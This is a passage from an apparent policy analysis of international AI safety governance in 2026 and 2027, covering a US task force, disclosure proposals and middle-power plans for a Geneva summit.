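Some advocates saw the task force as an opening. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Such a rule would give federal officials information about models that a company uses internally and never sells. The EU's authority is weakest over these models, so the developer's home government is the natural one to ask for this information.

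But this is weak evidence of a return, because Americans for Responsible Innovation had worked on federal policy throughout and GovAI had planned its Washington office before the accord. CeSIA and LawZero were responding to a French initiative, and the scientists who wrote in October asked for an international body. Organizations seem to have kept working where they already were. The larger change was that officials in Washington, London and Paris were now all discussing incident reporting and outside checks, so a group could offer much the same proposal in each capital.

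Not everyone believed that Washington had returned. A month after the accord, Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr wrote in Project Syndicate that the United States still lacked meaningful regulation and that voluntary commitments were not enough. They wanted middle powers to make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release testing and independent audits.

### The meetings of 2027

LaForge and Orr proposed that middle powers use the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027, to present a joint safety agenda and define red lines. They thought India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members could lead the effort. Of the five non-European countries they listed, only South Africa had signed the September statement at its launch. Japan, for one, would need persuading. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi joined Macron's meeting in November and called for more exchanges on risk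 assessment, but she did not sign the Paris Call and stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

Norway will chair cooperation on digital policy among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027 and has made frontier AI safety its main priority for the year, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The ministry says it will use the position to follow up the September call. Most of these countries already apply the AI Act, so they could begin with shared incident reporting without agreeing on a new law.

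By the time governments meet in Geneva, the American task force should have reported and the accord's committee should have held its first meeting. If the task force recommends a legal duty to report incidents, allied governments could ask for the same reports without seeming to impose foreign rules on American companies. If it recommends only further voluntary commitments, Burnham will find it harder to persuade the G20 to adopt anything stronger.
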